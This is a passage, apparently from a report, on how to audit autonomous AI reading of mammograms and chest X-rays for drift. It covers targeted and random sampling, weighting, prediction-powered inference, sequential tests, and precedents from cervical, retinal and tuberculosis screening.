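Radiologists already do some random checking. *Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) describes the usual form of peer review, in which a radiologist checks about two earlier cases, often chosen at random, at the start of a shift. According to the paper, this leaves most errors undetected, and it proposes reviewing the cases where an algorithm and the radiologist's report disagree. Autonomous reporting removes the radiologist's report, but a programme can still direct its auditors to suspicious examinations.

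Auditors can use the algorithm's own score to choose which examinations to read, because a missed cancer is more likely to have scored just below the operating point than near zero. Suppose the 3,000 highest-scoring cleared examinations in the example programme contain half of the missed cancers. Auditors who read those would find about 10 cancers in a normal year and 31 after Fault B. An alarm at 18 or more cancers would catch the fault in over 99% of years, with the same 2% chance of a false alarm as a random audit of 3,000 examinations.

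The results from St. Gallen suggest that half is optimistic but not absurd. The lower Philips threshold recovered four of the 12 missed cancers and flagged about 196 more mammograms. An audit of those 196 would have found four cancers, whereas 196 cleared mammograms chosen at random would have contained fewer than one on average. Blum and colleagues chose that threshold because it worked best on these same images, so the comparison favors the targeted audit. The audit would have missed the other eight cancers because their scores were below the threshold.

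A programme can also target its audit by machine, site or age, or after an equipment change. If Fault B struck only one of the ten machines, a random audit of 3,000 would include about 300 mammograms from it. These would contain on average 0.1 missed cancers before the fault and 0.3 after it, too few to reveal the change. If the equipment log showed that this machine had just received new software, the auditors could read every mammogram cleared from it for six months. That would also take 3,000 readings and would have a 39% chance of catching the fault, the same chance a random audit has of catching a programme-wide fault. A programme that had just begun to invite younger women could read more of their mammograms for the same reason.

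A serious weakness of enrichment by score is that the fault may change the scores. If Fault B makes the algorithm miss one type of tumour, the extra cancers could be anywhere among the cleared examinations. The table shows the effect on three audits of 3,000 readings each. The mixed audit takes 1,500 readings from the top 3,000 scores and 1,500 at random from the other 57,000, and raises the alarm at 11 cancers in the upper group or two in the lower.

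| Audit | False alarm in a year | Fault caught if half of all misses stay in the top 3,000 | Fault caught if the extra misses are scattered evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 39% | 39% |
| Top 3,000 scores | 2% | over 99% | 9% |
| Mixed | 5% | 93% | 42% |

It can get worse than 9%. If the fault also lowered the scores of the 21 cancers the algorithm was already missing, the top 3,000 would hold only about three of the 63. Auditors used to finding 10 cancers a year would find three and might well conclude that the algorithm had improved. Part of any enriched audit should stay random, because a mixed audit gives up little when missed cancers still rank near the top by score and keeps a reasonable chance of detecting the fault when they do not.

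### Weighting the results

The cancers from an enriched audit can't simply be added up and multiplied, because the auditors looked harder in some places than in others. The standard solution is inverse-probability weighting. If examination i had a probability πᵢ of being read, each cancer found counts as 1/πᵢ cancers:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the cancers found

In the mixed audit, auditors read a random half of the examinations in the upper group, so each cancer they find there counts as two. They read a random 1,500 of the 57,000 in the lower group, so each cancer there counts as 38. If they find 16 cancers in the upper group and one in the lower, the estimate is 32 + 38 = 70 misses, close to the true 63. With the same 16 cancers in the upper group, the estimate would be 32 if they found none in the lower group and 108 if they found two. The estimates would average out to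 the true number over many such audits, but any single estimate can be far off.

The mixed audit is much better at detecting a problem than 3,000 random readings, but it estimates the total number of misses no more precisely. That estimate is most precise when the chance of reading an examination is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error for examinations like it, a result that *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) builds on. Misses are about 19 times as concentrated in the upper group, so the auditors should read it at √19, or about 4.4, times the rate of the lower group. This gives 560 readings from the upper group and 2,440 from the lower, and cuts the standard error by about a sixth.

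Li and colleagues mainly examine what happens when the uncertainty estimates used to choose cases are wrong. If a missed cancer had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being read and is selected, it counts as 1,000 misses, so a few badly chosen probabilities can ruin the estimate. In their example, a post-election survey, a model predicted who approved of a candidate and the researchers questioned the people whose predictions were least certain. They had deliberately trained the model on little data, and its uncertainty estimates were poor. The resulting survey estimate was less accurate than one from questioning the same number of people at random.

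Their remedy is to blend the two:

π = (1 − ρ) × guided probability + ρ × uniform probability

At ρ = 0 the scores alone determine which studies are audited, and at ρ = 1 the audit is random. The method picks the ρ with the smallest estimated variance, allowing for the possibility that the error estimates are wrong. In the survey, the blend beat both guided and random sampling. But the researchers tested it on social-science data. The guarantee that it does no worse than random sampling holds for large samples, and an audit that finds one to three cancers is effectively a small one.

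Weighting also works only if every examination has some chance of being read. If auditors read only the 3,000 examinations with the highest scores, the other 57,000 have no chance of being read, and no weight can correct for that.

### Combining the readings with the scores

Prediction-powered inference uses a small read sample to correct the algorithm's output on all examinations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

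estimate = (1/N) Σ f(all N examinations) − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)(the n examinations read)

Here f is the algorithm's answer and Y is the radiologist's. The first term takes the algorithm at its word. The second measures how far it was wrong, on average, in the sample, and subtracts that. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. Reading the sample alone gives 1.96 × √(σ²(Y)/n). The combination is therefore worthwhile when the algorithm's errors vary less than the answers themselves, and when N is much larger than n.

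Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of 10,000 chest X-rays is abnormal. Its algorithm flags 1,100, or 11%. Radiologists read 500 at random and find that the algorithm wrongly flagged 13 and wrongly cleared eight. The five extra false flags mean the algorithm's figure is about one percentage point too high. The corrected estimate is 10%, with a margin of error of 1.9 points either way. The 500 readings alone would give a margin of 2.6 points.

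The correction comes from people reading current images, so the estimate stays right when the scores drift, unlike one made by adding up the scores alone. A bad algorithm widens the interval instead of shifting it away from the true value. According to *PPI++* (2023), poor predictions can make the original intervals wider than those from the read sample alone, and the paper adjusts the method to adapt to the quality of the predictions.

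For a random audit of cleared mammograms, though, the method gains almost nothing. Every cleared examination has a score below the operating point, which the earlier calculation set at 0.003, and the scores barely help identify which examinations contain the 21 cancers. Even perfectly calibrated scores would reduce the variance by less than 0.3%. The method is better suited to estimating rates of common findings, such as the share of X-rays that are abnormal.

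A second algorithm helps more if the programme uses it to choose which examinations to read. Suppose it flags 1,200 of the cleared mammograms, and these include 17 of the 21 missed cancers. Splitting 3,000 readings by the square-root rule would put about 680 on the flagged examinations and 2,320 on the unflagged ones. The standard error would be roughly half that of a random audit. If both products miss the same kinds of cancer, only the readings of unflagged examinations can reveal it.

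*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several predictors that differ in cost and accuracy. For each case, the method chooses which predictors to run and sets the probability that an expert checks it, within a single budget. In tests that included verifying AI-written hospital summaries and estimating how common an underactive thyroid is, the intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than with one predictor at budgets where the choice of predictors mattered. None of the tests used images.

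The method also needs a batch of fully labelled cases to learn where the predictors are unreliable, and Brawand and colleagues warn that drift would invalidate what it has learned. It could then assign too few expert reviews to the group of patients in which the algorithm had got worse. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every case keeps some chance of being checked, but the reduction in expert reviews that justified the method may disappear just when the programme needs a precise estimate.

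### Running the audit

An auditor who knows that the algorithm has called an examination normal may look less carefully. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, 30 radiologists at a British teleradiology company checked a brain-haemorrhage detector. They looked at each scan before seeing the original report and the algorithm's marked image, and nobody audited their own reports. The sampling was less rigorous, because auditors picked cases from a shared list according to which clients' systems they could log in to. The chance of a given scan being picked is unknown, so the results can't be weighted.

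The simplest way to blind auditors in a screening programme is to mix the audited examinations into the ordinary reading list and hide the algorithm's scores for the whole list. In the example programme, the 3,000 audited examinations would join 40,000 that the algorithm had sent to radiologists, making up about 7% of the list. Radiologists would have no reason to treat them differently. The women audited would have to wait for a human report, and some would be called back for further tests. At the recall rate of London's first readers, radiologists would flag 140 of the 3,000 examinations as suspicious, for about one cancer, although mammograms the algorithm had cleared should look less suspicious than average.

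A separate audit list is easier to organise but hard to read well, because in a normal year there is only one cancer in about 2,900 mammograms. An auditor could read for months without seeing one and stop expecting to. The programme can counter this by seeding the list with mammograms from women whose cancers are already confirmed. The seeds keep auditors alert and measure the share of cancers they catch. If they catch 51 of 60 seeded cancers, or 85%, the programme can divide the number of cancers they find among the real examinations by 0.85 to estimate the total, including those they missed. The 60 seeds would make up 2% of the list, far more than the real cancers.

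The cancers seeded into the audit have to resemble those the algorithm clears, since an obvious tumour would not test the auditors. Running the algorithm on mammograms from before it went live would supply about 21 suitable cancers for each year covered. The seeded images should come from the same type of machine as the real examinations, or the auditors will learn to spot them by their appearance. Someone also has to make sure that no seeded result ends up in a patient's record.

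An audit also doesn't need a fixed number of readings. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, which he developed for inspecting wartime production, the programme keeps a running total. To tell a miss rate of 0.35 per 1,000 from one of 1.05, it adds 1.10 (the natural logarithm of three) for each cancer found and subtracts 0.0007 for each clean reading. If the total reaches 2.99, the programme raises the alarm, and if the total falls to −1.74, it gives the all-clear. These limits give roughly the same error rates as the 9,000-reading audit.

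Four cancers in the first 2,000 readings would trigger the alarm, and no cancers in the first 2,500 would end the test with an all-clear. On average the test takes about 5,000 readings to reach a verdict, with or without a fault, instead of 9,000. A new test begins after each all-clear. A fault that starts mid-test will take longer to detect, because the clean readings before it have already lowered the total.

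Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend such sequential looks, together with guided labelling, because confirmed diagnoses are scarce. They propose a formal test in which the hospital sets in advance the largest fall in performance it will tolerate, τ, and then tests whether performance before minus performance now exceeds τ. The choice of τ matters a great deal, because a programme that tolerated a six-point fall in sensitivity would tolerate Fault B. They also cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

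Auditing should be heaviest right after a change. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, suggests that changes in equipment, protocols or patients could trigger a fresh evaluation of the algorithm. Cardoso and colleagues propose a blinded expert reading of a recent set of cases whenever someone suspects drift. In the example programme, reading every cleared examination for the eight weeks after a new algorithm version would supply 9,000 readings, as many as the larger annual audit. It would also protect the women screened in those weeks, since a radiologist would see all their mammograms.

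### The Moscow programme

*Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, by Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, is the most detailed published account of auditing a mammography algorithm in use. It describes more than two years of monitoring a commercial product in Moscow. The product analysed every mammogram from the participating sites, over 6,000 a month, while radiologists made all the final readings. One expert compared the algorithm's output with their own judgement on 80 randomly chosen mammograms a month, marking each result as correct, wrongly assessed, a false positive or a false negative. Because experts were scarce, these audits took place only at the start and end of the monitoring phase and after each software update, covering 480 mammograms over a total of six months.

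Over that time the score based on these checks rose from 54% to 80%, and the city required more than 80% before the product could enter its insurance programme. The checks were evidently good at finding common faults that the developer could fix, but they would be almost useless for finding missed cancers among cleared examinations. By the rule of three, if 80 readings find no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 4%. In the example programme, 480 cleared mammograms would contain an average of about 0.2 missed cancers before Fault B and 0.5 after it.

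The developer released six updates. After each of the four that changed the algorithm's architecture or core functions, the team repeated a test on 100 mammograms, half from women with confirmed cancer. The product had to reach an accuracy above 80% and come within 10% of the developer's own figures. After the fifth update, its accuracy was 12% below the developer's claim. Its sensitivity was 81%, compared with 90% in the previous test, but with only 50 cancers the confidence intervals overlapped widely (69% to 93%, and 82% to 99%).

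Once the product was in the insurance programme, the team switched to a targeted audit. Every month, software compared the algorithm's category for each mammogram with the radiologist's, and an expert reviewed the critical disagreements. These made up 0.08% of 547,909 mammograms, or roughly 440. On average, the expert agreed with the algorithm in 32% of them and with the radiologist in 50%. This audit finds errors with few expert reviews, but it would no longer work once the algorithm began to clear mammograms without a radiologist.

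The 100-case test would still work after that day, and it is powerful for its size. Among 50 cancers, a drop in sensitivity from 97% to 91% raises the expected misses from 1.5 to 4.5. The test therefore gives slightly more information about Fault B than reading 3,000 randomly chosen cleared mammograms. A programme should run such a test on every new version of its algorithm before any patient depends on it. The test can't check the algorithm on a new mammography machine, because the archive holds only images from the old one, the problem the Scottish team faced.

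## The case for continued human reading: earlier programmes that removed the reader

Before ChestLink or Vara's product existed, screening programmes were already using software to clear cervical smears in the United States, retinal photographs in Scotland, and chest X-rays for tuberculosis. People continued to read some of the smears and retinal photographs, while in tuberculosis screening a laboratory test took over much of the checking from people. Supporters of audits can cite all three as precedents, although few of the images people read were ones the software had cleared.

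### Cervical smears in the United States

Laboratory technicians examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, under a microscope for cancer and for changes that can lead to it. AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath and later sold as FocalPoint, began as a check on the technicians. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* reports that in the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and a rival, PAPNET, for re-examining slides that people had already screened.

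Permission to clear slides took longer. An FDA advisory panel rejected the idea in September 1996, and NeoPath returned with results from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The FDA approved AutoPap for first reading in 1998. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* cites a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, in which the machine was more accurate overall than practice at the time and reduced both missed disease and false alarms.

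Under the approval, AutoPap could clear at most 25% of the slides it processed successfully, and laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated high-risk. It also had to select at least 15% of slides for a second manual review. In *Primary screening for cervical cancer precursors*, AutoPap could not process 977 of 9,665 specimens, 12 of which contained abnormal cells. At that failure rate, it could clear at most about 22% of all slides, compared with 60% of examinations in the example programme.

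A separate federal rule covers human readers. Laboratories must re-read slides from at least 10% of the cases that their staff have interpreted as negative. The sample must include some cases chosen at random and, where possible, some from women with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The first reader must not know which slides will be reviewed. The review must finish before the result goes out, so that any abnormality it finds is included in the woman's report. Laboratories with only one technical employee are exempt.

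The obvious criticism is that re-reading a random tenth of the slides finds at most about a tenth of the misses. *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* covers about three million Polish smears from 2010 to 2013 and identifies 613 negative reports that preceded a diagnosis of invasive cervical cancer, or 2.1 per 10,000 negative smears. Re-reading a random tenth would have meant checking nearly 300,000 slides to reach about 61 of the 613, and some of those 61 would have contained nothing to find. Missed precancers are more common than missed cancers, so a real programme would find more misses than this.

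The Polish researchers instead started from the women who had developed cancer. They asked laboratories for the 613 suspect slides and 1,226 randomly chosen ones, two for each suspect slide, so that the three experts re-reading them would not know which women had developed cancer. This takes far less reading than a random audit, but it is slow. The experts re-read the slides between 2018 and 2021. Laboratories provided only 431 of the 613 suspect slides and refused or were unable to provide the rest.

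For autonomous reporting, the wording of the American rule matters more than its yield, because the rule applies to cases that qualified people have interpreted as negative. Nobody interprets the slides that AutoPap sets aside, so as worded the rule does not cover them. The 15% that AutoPap picks out go to a *second* manual review, which implies that a person has already read them once. Both safeguards therefore mainly catch technicians' mistakes and would be unlikely to reveal that AutoPap had begun to set aside abnormal slides.

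At least one newer product, the Genius Cervical AI algorithm, selects areas of interest on a digital slide to assist the person making the diagnosis, according to the FDA's *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI algorithm*.

### Retinal photographs in Scotland

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is the leading cause of blindness among working-age people in high-income countries and causes no symptoms until it is advanced (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). A patient whose retinal photograph is wrongly cleared is therefore in much the same position as a woman whose mammogram is wrongly cleared.

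The Scottish programme started in 2003 and covered the whole country by 2007. It takes a single photograph of the centre of each retina and grades the images centrally. When a photograph is unusable, staff examine the eye with a slit lamp, a type of microscope. *Rates of referable eye disease* reports that 4.2% of the grades in its data came from these examinations.

Without automation, a first grader looks at every photograph and passes any that show suspected disease to a second grader. Scotland replaced the first grader with software called iGradingM. The second grader sees only the photographs that the software flags, and decides whether the patient should go to hospital or come back for routine screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Corneal Confocal Microscopy* reports that this cut manual grading by more than 35%.

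Scotland therefore kept some human reading, but only the kind that the example programme keeps, in which radiologists read the 40% of mammograms that the algorithm passes on. This reading catches the algorithm's false alarms but not its misses.

Other parts of quality assurance can cover that gap. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) lists the usual methods in established programmes, including test sets, checks on how often graders agree, visits by outside assessors and, in England, quarterly figures such as the share of patients referred after grading. A test set works as well for software as for a person. Agreement between graders can't be measured on cleared photographs, because no second grader has looked at them.

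*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* tested the same family of software in South London. It compared the software's results with routine human grades and sent disagreements to arbitration. As in the study of head CTs from 2020, any disease that both the software and the human graders missed went unrecorded.

Scotland has good data for tracking outcomes. A national register covers an estimated 99% or more of people with diagnosed diabetes, and the screening system stores the photographs and can generate the referrals to eye clinics. For each new referral, the programme could have someone re-read the last photograph that the software cleared. This would be equivalent to reviewing the mammograms of women with interval cancers, but without waiting for a separate registry.

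IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, removes the second grader as well. A primary-care clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to test again in 12 months. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries once they learn that a device may have contributed to them. This duty is a poor safeguard against drift, because a patient who is wrongly cleared may not lose sight until years later.

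### A laboratory test in place of the reader

In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a conditional recommendation that tuberculosis programmes may use software in place of human readers of chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. WHO (2025) has kept the recommendation. Programmes have a sputum test for the bacteria in place of a radiologist's second opinion.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a toolkit from April 2021, explains how to use that test to choose a threshold:

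1. Recruit people from the population that the programme will screen.
2. Take a chest X-ray of each person, record the software's score, and test their sputum whatever the score.
3. Work out the sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold, along with the number of missed cases and the cost of follow-up tests.
4. Choose the threshold that gives the best balance for the programme.

In the second step, people whom the software would clear get the same test as everyone else, so the missed cases are in the data from the start. The number of confirmed cases needed comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

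n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

Here Se is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five points, n is 138. Dividing n by the prevalence gives the number of people to test. The last column uses the toolkit's price of 13 US dollars per test.

| Share of people with tuberculosis | People to test | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 690 | $8,970 |
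| 10% | 1,380 | $17,940 |
| 2% | 6,900 | $89,700 |
| 0.5% | 27,600 | $358,800 |

According to the toolkit, the cost may become prohibitive below a prevalence of about 1%. The toolkit also describes a cheaper design that takes known cases from existing records and needs only 276 people, but it may be hard to make those people resemble the ones the programme will screen.

Many programmes do less. Stop TB Partnership lists four strategies, from "set and forget" to the full study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes an intermediate approach, used by a Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila with version 7 of CAD4TB. The team began with a threshold of 25, which matched the 35% of people its radiologists had been sending for tests. After two weeks the software was sending 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight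 months later the team raised it again, to 32. Referrals fell from 32.6% of people to under 25%, and the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

If tuberculosis was equally common before and after that last change, the new threshold missed about one in seven of the cases that the old one would have found. Prevalence may have changed, though, since a mobile project reaches different people from month to month. The team knew how many people it had referred and how many cases were confirmed, but not how many of the people it did not refer had tuberculosis. Both adjustments raised the threshold, which reduces the number of tests but misses more patients.

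A Ugandan study, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, asked everyone who scored above 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sputum. This threshold is much lower than a working programme would set, so the study found many of the cases that a normal threshold would miss. The researchers still had to make assumptions about tuberculosis in people who scored lower.

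### When a new version moves the scores

Each calibration applies to only one version of the software. After the South African update described earlier, CAD4TB missed three times as many cases at the same threshold, which is the dangerous kind of fault. Codlin and colleagues found the opposite in Ho Chi Minh City when they ran two versions of Lunit INSIGHT CXR on X-rays from 2,708 people, 280 of whom had a positive sputum test.

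| | Version 3.1 | Version 3.9, old threshold | Version 3.9, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.480 |
| Cases found | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| Cases missed | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| People sent for a test unnecessarily | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |

The median score had risen from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, the new version would have increased testing by 36%, which a laboratory would notice within days. With the new threshold, the two versions performed almost identically.

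Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old performance. When Fehr and colleagues matched each version of CAD4TB as closely as they could to a radiologist's sensitivity, version 6 flagged 23.7% of people for a sputum test and version 7 flagged 33.5%. Version 7 also detected slightly fewer cases. A programme that had budgeted for version 6 would have had to pay for about 40% more tests.

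A programme also cannot borrow a threshold from elsewhere. Version 7 matched the local radiologists at a threshold of 20 in rural KwaZulu-Natal and 58 in the Dhaka data of Qin and colleagues. The Dhaka radiologists were more sensitive than those in KwaZulu-Natal, which on its own would call for a lower threshold in Dhaka. But everyone in the Dhaka sample had symptoms, and according to the WHO toolkit, such patients tend to have more severe disease, which is easier to see on an X-ray.

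These comparisons needed no new patients, because the researchers ran the software on stored X-rays with known sputum results. A programme that runs one full calibration study can reuse its X-rays and results for every later version of the software, as long as its equipment and population stay the same. But the collection has to include people whose X-rays looked normal, and most collections don't. In Ho Chi Minh City, the project screened 30,135 people and tested 3,231, mainly those whose X-rays a radiologist had found suspicious. Codlin and colleagues warn that their collection has too few normal X-rays to be used for choosing a threshold for routine use.

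*Beyond overall accuracy*, a review from October 2026, recommends treating a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. The programme should lock the version in use, run the new one alongside it in silent mode, recalibrate, and be able to return to the old version. When it can't test everyone, it should audit a random sample of the people the software has cleared, using a sputum test instead of a radiologist's reading, and weight the results accordingly.

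WHO's toolkit still includes an option in which a human reader checks all the X-rays that the software calls abnormal and 10% of those it calls normal. Another option on the same list is to replace human readers entirely. WHO advises that, after calibration, programmes keep comparing the software with human readers and laboratory results, and track the share of X-rays the software calls abnormal.

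### What carries over to mammograms and chest X-rays

WHO's 10% would be a reasonable size for an audit of mammograms. In the example programme, that is 6,000 readings a year, which would be expected to find about two missed cancers before Fault B and six after it. An alarm set at six or more missed cancers would catch the fault in about 60% of years and give a false alarm in one year out of 50.

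The sputum test is much harder to replace in breast screening. In the example programme, 0.7% of the women have visible cancer, which is below the prevalence at which WHO expects a full study to become prohibitively expensive. Measuring a sensitivity of 97% to within three points, half the drop that Fault B causes, would take about 124 visible cancers. Finding that many would mean giving about 17,700 women a reference test that doesn't depend on the mammogram. MRI is the most likely candidate, but at an assumed price of $300 a scan the study would cost $5.3 million, compared with about $230,000 for the same number of sputum tests. MRI also finds cancers that don't show on a mammogram, so radiologists would have to go back to the mammograms to decide which cancers the algorithm should have caught.

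A sputum test can confirm that the software was right about tuberculosis, but a normal report on a general chest X-ray also rules out tumours, pneumonia, a collapsed lung and much else, and no single cheap test covers them all. CT comes closest, but it costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation than an X-ray. A hospital could use the sputum test to check the tuberculosis finding, but would need human readers or later scans to check the rest.

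AutoPap's restrictions would transfer more easily because they need no reference test. A breast programme could cap the share of mammograms that the algorithm clears and send women at high risk straight to a radiologist. The extra reading would take radiologists' time, but the cap would also have limited the effect of a fault like the one on the Philips machine in St. Gallen, where 95% of the examinations fell below the shared threshold. With a limit of 60% on each machine, radiologists would have read at least another 35% of that machine's mammograms, starting with the highest scores, even if nobody had noticed the fault.

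## Is human review the only dependable ground truth?

Outside tuberculosis screening, no cheap laboratory test can stand in for the reader, so many radiologists conclude that people will have to go on reading some cleared examinations for as long as an algorithm is in use. Their argument has four premises:

1. Automatic signals cannot detect a fault that hides only a few cancers.
2. Patient outcomes arrive too late to protect the people affected.
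3. Only a human reader can say today whether an image shows a tumour.
4. A hospital cannot check a vendor's monitoring reports without readers of its own.

Fault B supports the premise about automatic signals, since the normal-call rate would take decades to reveal it. But the premise applies to fewer faults than it suggests. A simple weekly count would have revealed the faults in Scotland and London. Nobody has yet documented a fault confined to the cancers in a service where the algorithm reports alone, although without readers, nobody would be likely to notice one. The complaint about outcomes is also fair, because a complete count of interval cancers takes three years in the example programme.

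### Radiologists on both sides

Warren Gefter, a retired chest radiologist from the University of Pennsylvania, defended human reading in a debate at the RSNA's 2025 meeting. He said that autonomous AI would need highly reliable, continuous drift detection, and that such methods "frankly, do not exist currently" (Carey, *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*). Amy Patel, who directs a breast care centre in Missouri, raised similar doubts about mammograms in Hall's *The Reading Room Podcast* (2026), after Vara received its certificate. She asked whether the evidence and regulation were strong enough to justify removing a human reader, and said that drift monitoring had not fully reassured her.

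Professional bodies have held a similar position for years. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Leaders Urge Proceeding with Caution with Autonomous AI* (2020) describes a letter in which the American College of Radiology and the RSNA told the FDA that autonomous tools were not yet safe. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists asks its members to supervise AI closely, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*.

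Gefter objected mainly to AI that interprets every chest X-ray. He accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks such as identifying normal X-rays, which is what ChestLink does. In an informal poll in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% of respondents sided with him, but the question was about fully autonomous interpretation, so the result is weak evidence of what radiologists think about AI clearing normal examinations.

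His opponent, Saurabh Jha, compared a chest X-ray to an automated white blood cell count, which no pathologist repeats by hand. The comparison also supports some checking, because laboratories regularly run control samples with known values through their analysers. An archive of confirmed cancers can serve as the control for a new version of an algorithm, but not for a new mammography machine. Jha himself expects radiologists to take on quality control without looking at every X-ray.

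Radiologists have a financial interest in the answer, just as vendors do. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said on the same podcast as Patel that autonomous reading could sharply change how breast radiologists earn their income, because many are paid by volume and screening provides much of that volume.

The premise about vendors is partly right. Ten of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. A hospital in that position has nothing to compare with a vendor's figures. Without any new human reading, it could count the studies its AI calls normal and test each new version on archived cancers. Neither check would reveal that the algorithm had begun to miss cancers on a new imaging machine if its scores for healthy breasts stayed the same.

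### How often readers miss cancers and disagree

Human readers are far from perfect, but the first reader's sensitivity of 43.7% in the study of Google's algorithm understates how well readers find visible tumours. Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. Of the 2,001 cancers, 1,125 were found between screening rounds or at the next round, and many of those were probably invisible on the first mammogram. In Scotland, where the count included only cancers that screening had found, the first reader flagged 86%.

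Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, compared pairs of readers in the English programme. Two people read each of 401,682 women's mammograms without seeing each other's decision. They agreed on whether to recall 93.6% of women at a first screening and 97.2% at later ones. Much of this agreement was on women whom almost any reader would send home. Of the 26,929 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall, both readers wanted to recall only 12,667 (47%).

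A common way to allow for easy agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. At first screenings, chance would produce 83.3% agreement, so kappa is (0.936 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or about 0.62. Quinn and colleagues advise against using kappa in screening because its value depends heavily on how rare recalls are.

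The figures for women with cancer are more useful for judging an audit. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 6,856 of the women at that screening, at the next one, or in between. The first reader had recalled 51% of these women and the second 54%. In 680 cases, only one of the two had recalled the woman.

Annemiek Snoeckx, who chairs radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, called chest X-rays "one of the hardest exams to interpret well" at a 2026 congress session that AuntMinnieEurope covered. In *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, readers agreed on whether the X-ray was normal in 87.9% of 240 cases, with a kappa of 0.59.

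The wording of the question can matter as much as the reader's skill. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists in India reached a kappa of 0.83 when they judged whether a film suggested tuberculosis, but only 0.45 when they judged whether it was abnormal. The set had just 60 films, and the interval for the lower figure is 0.12 to 0.78. Still, the gap makes sense because radiologists have no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that some studies count old scars and harmless variants as abnormal and others do not. Auditors would probably get more consistent answers by asking whether the film shows anything that needs follow-up.

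### Reading when almost everything is normal

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for an object. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

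In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening lists of 14 radiologists at a large American hospital over nine months. The mammograms carried invented names, and radiologists learned that a case had been planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report. None reported recognising a planted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

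Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 mammograms, half of which had cancer, in one session. They missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers the group had missed in routine work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be chance but fits the usual explanation that people demand stronger evidence before they report something rare.

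The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of rarity, because the radiologists knew in the second session that they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should not have made them more careful than they were with what seemed to be real patients.

The effect could be severe in an audit. Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms in the routine part of the experiment, but it is present in only 0.035% of the example programme's cleared examinations. Nobody seems to have measured how well radiologists read when cancer is that rare. Christiane Kuhl, who directs radiology at Aachen University Hospital, told AuntMinnieEurope that reading hundreds of mammograms without finding a cancer is "an inhuman task". Her remark is another argument against a separate audit list.

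### Finding a cancer and confirming it

Biopsies, follow-up and laboratory tests are better evidence than a radiologist's opinion, but a biopsy needs a suspicious area to sample. In a mammogram audit, the radiologist finds that area and the biopsy shows whether it is cancer. This removes the radiologist's false alarms from the count, so only the cancers that the radiologist overlooks distort it. The audit therefore gives a minimum for the number of cancers that the algorithm has cleared.

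This also answers much of the objection that radiologists can't evaluate an algorithm that outperforms them. The objection holds when a radiologist's opinion is the ground truth. In the Danish chest X-ray study, the hospitals' reports missed far more abnormal X-rays than the algorithm did, so with those reports as ground truth, many of the algorithm's correct flags would have counted as false alarms.

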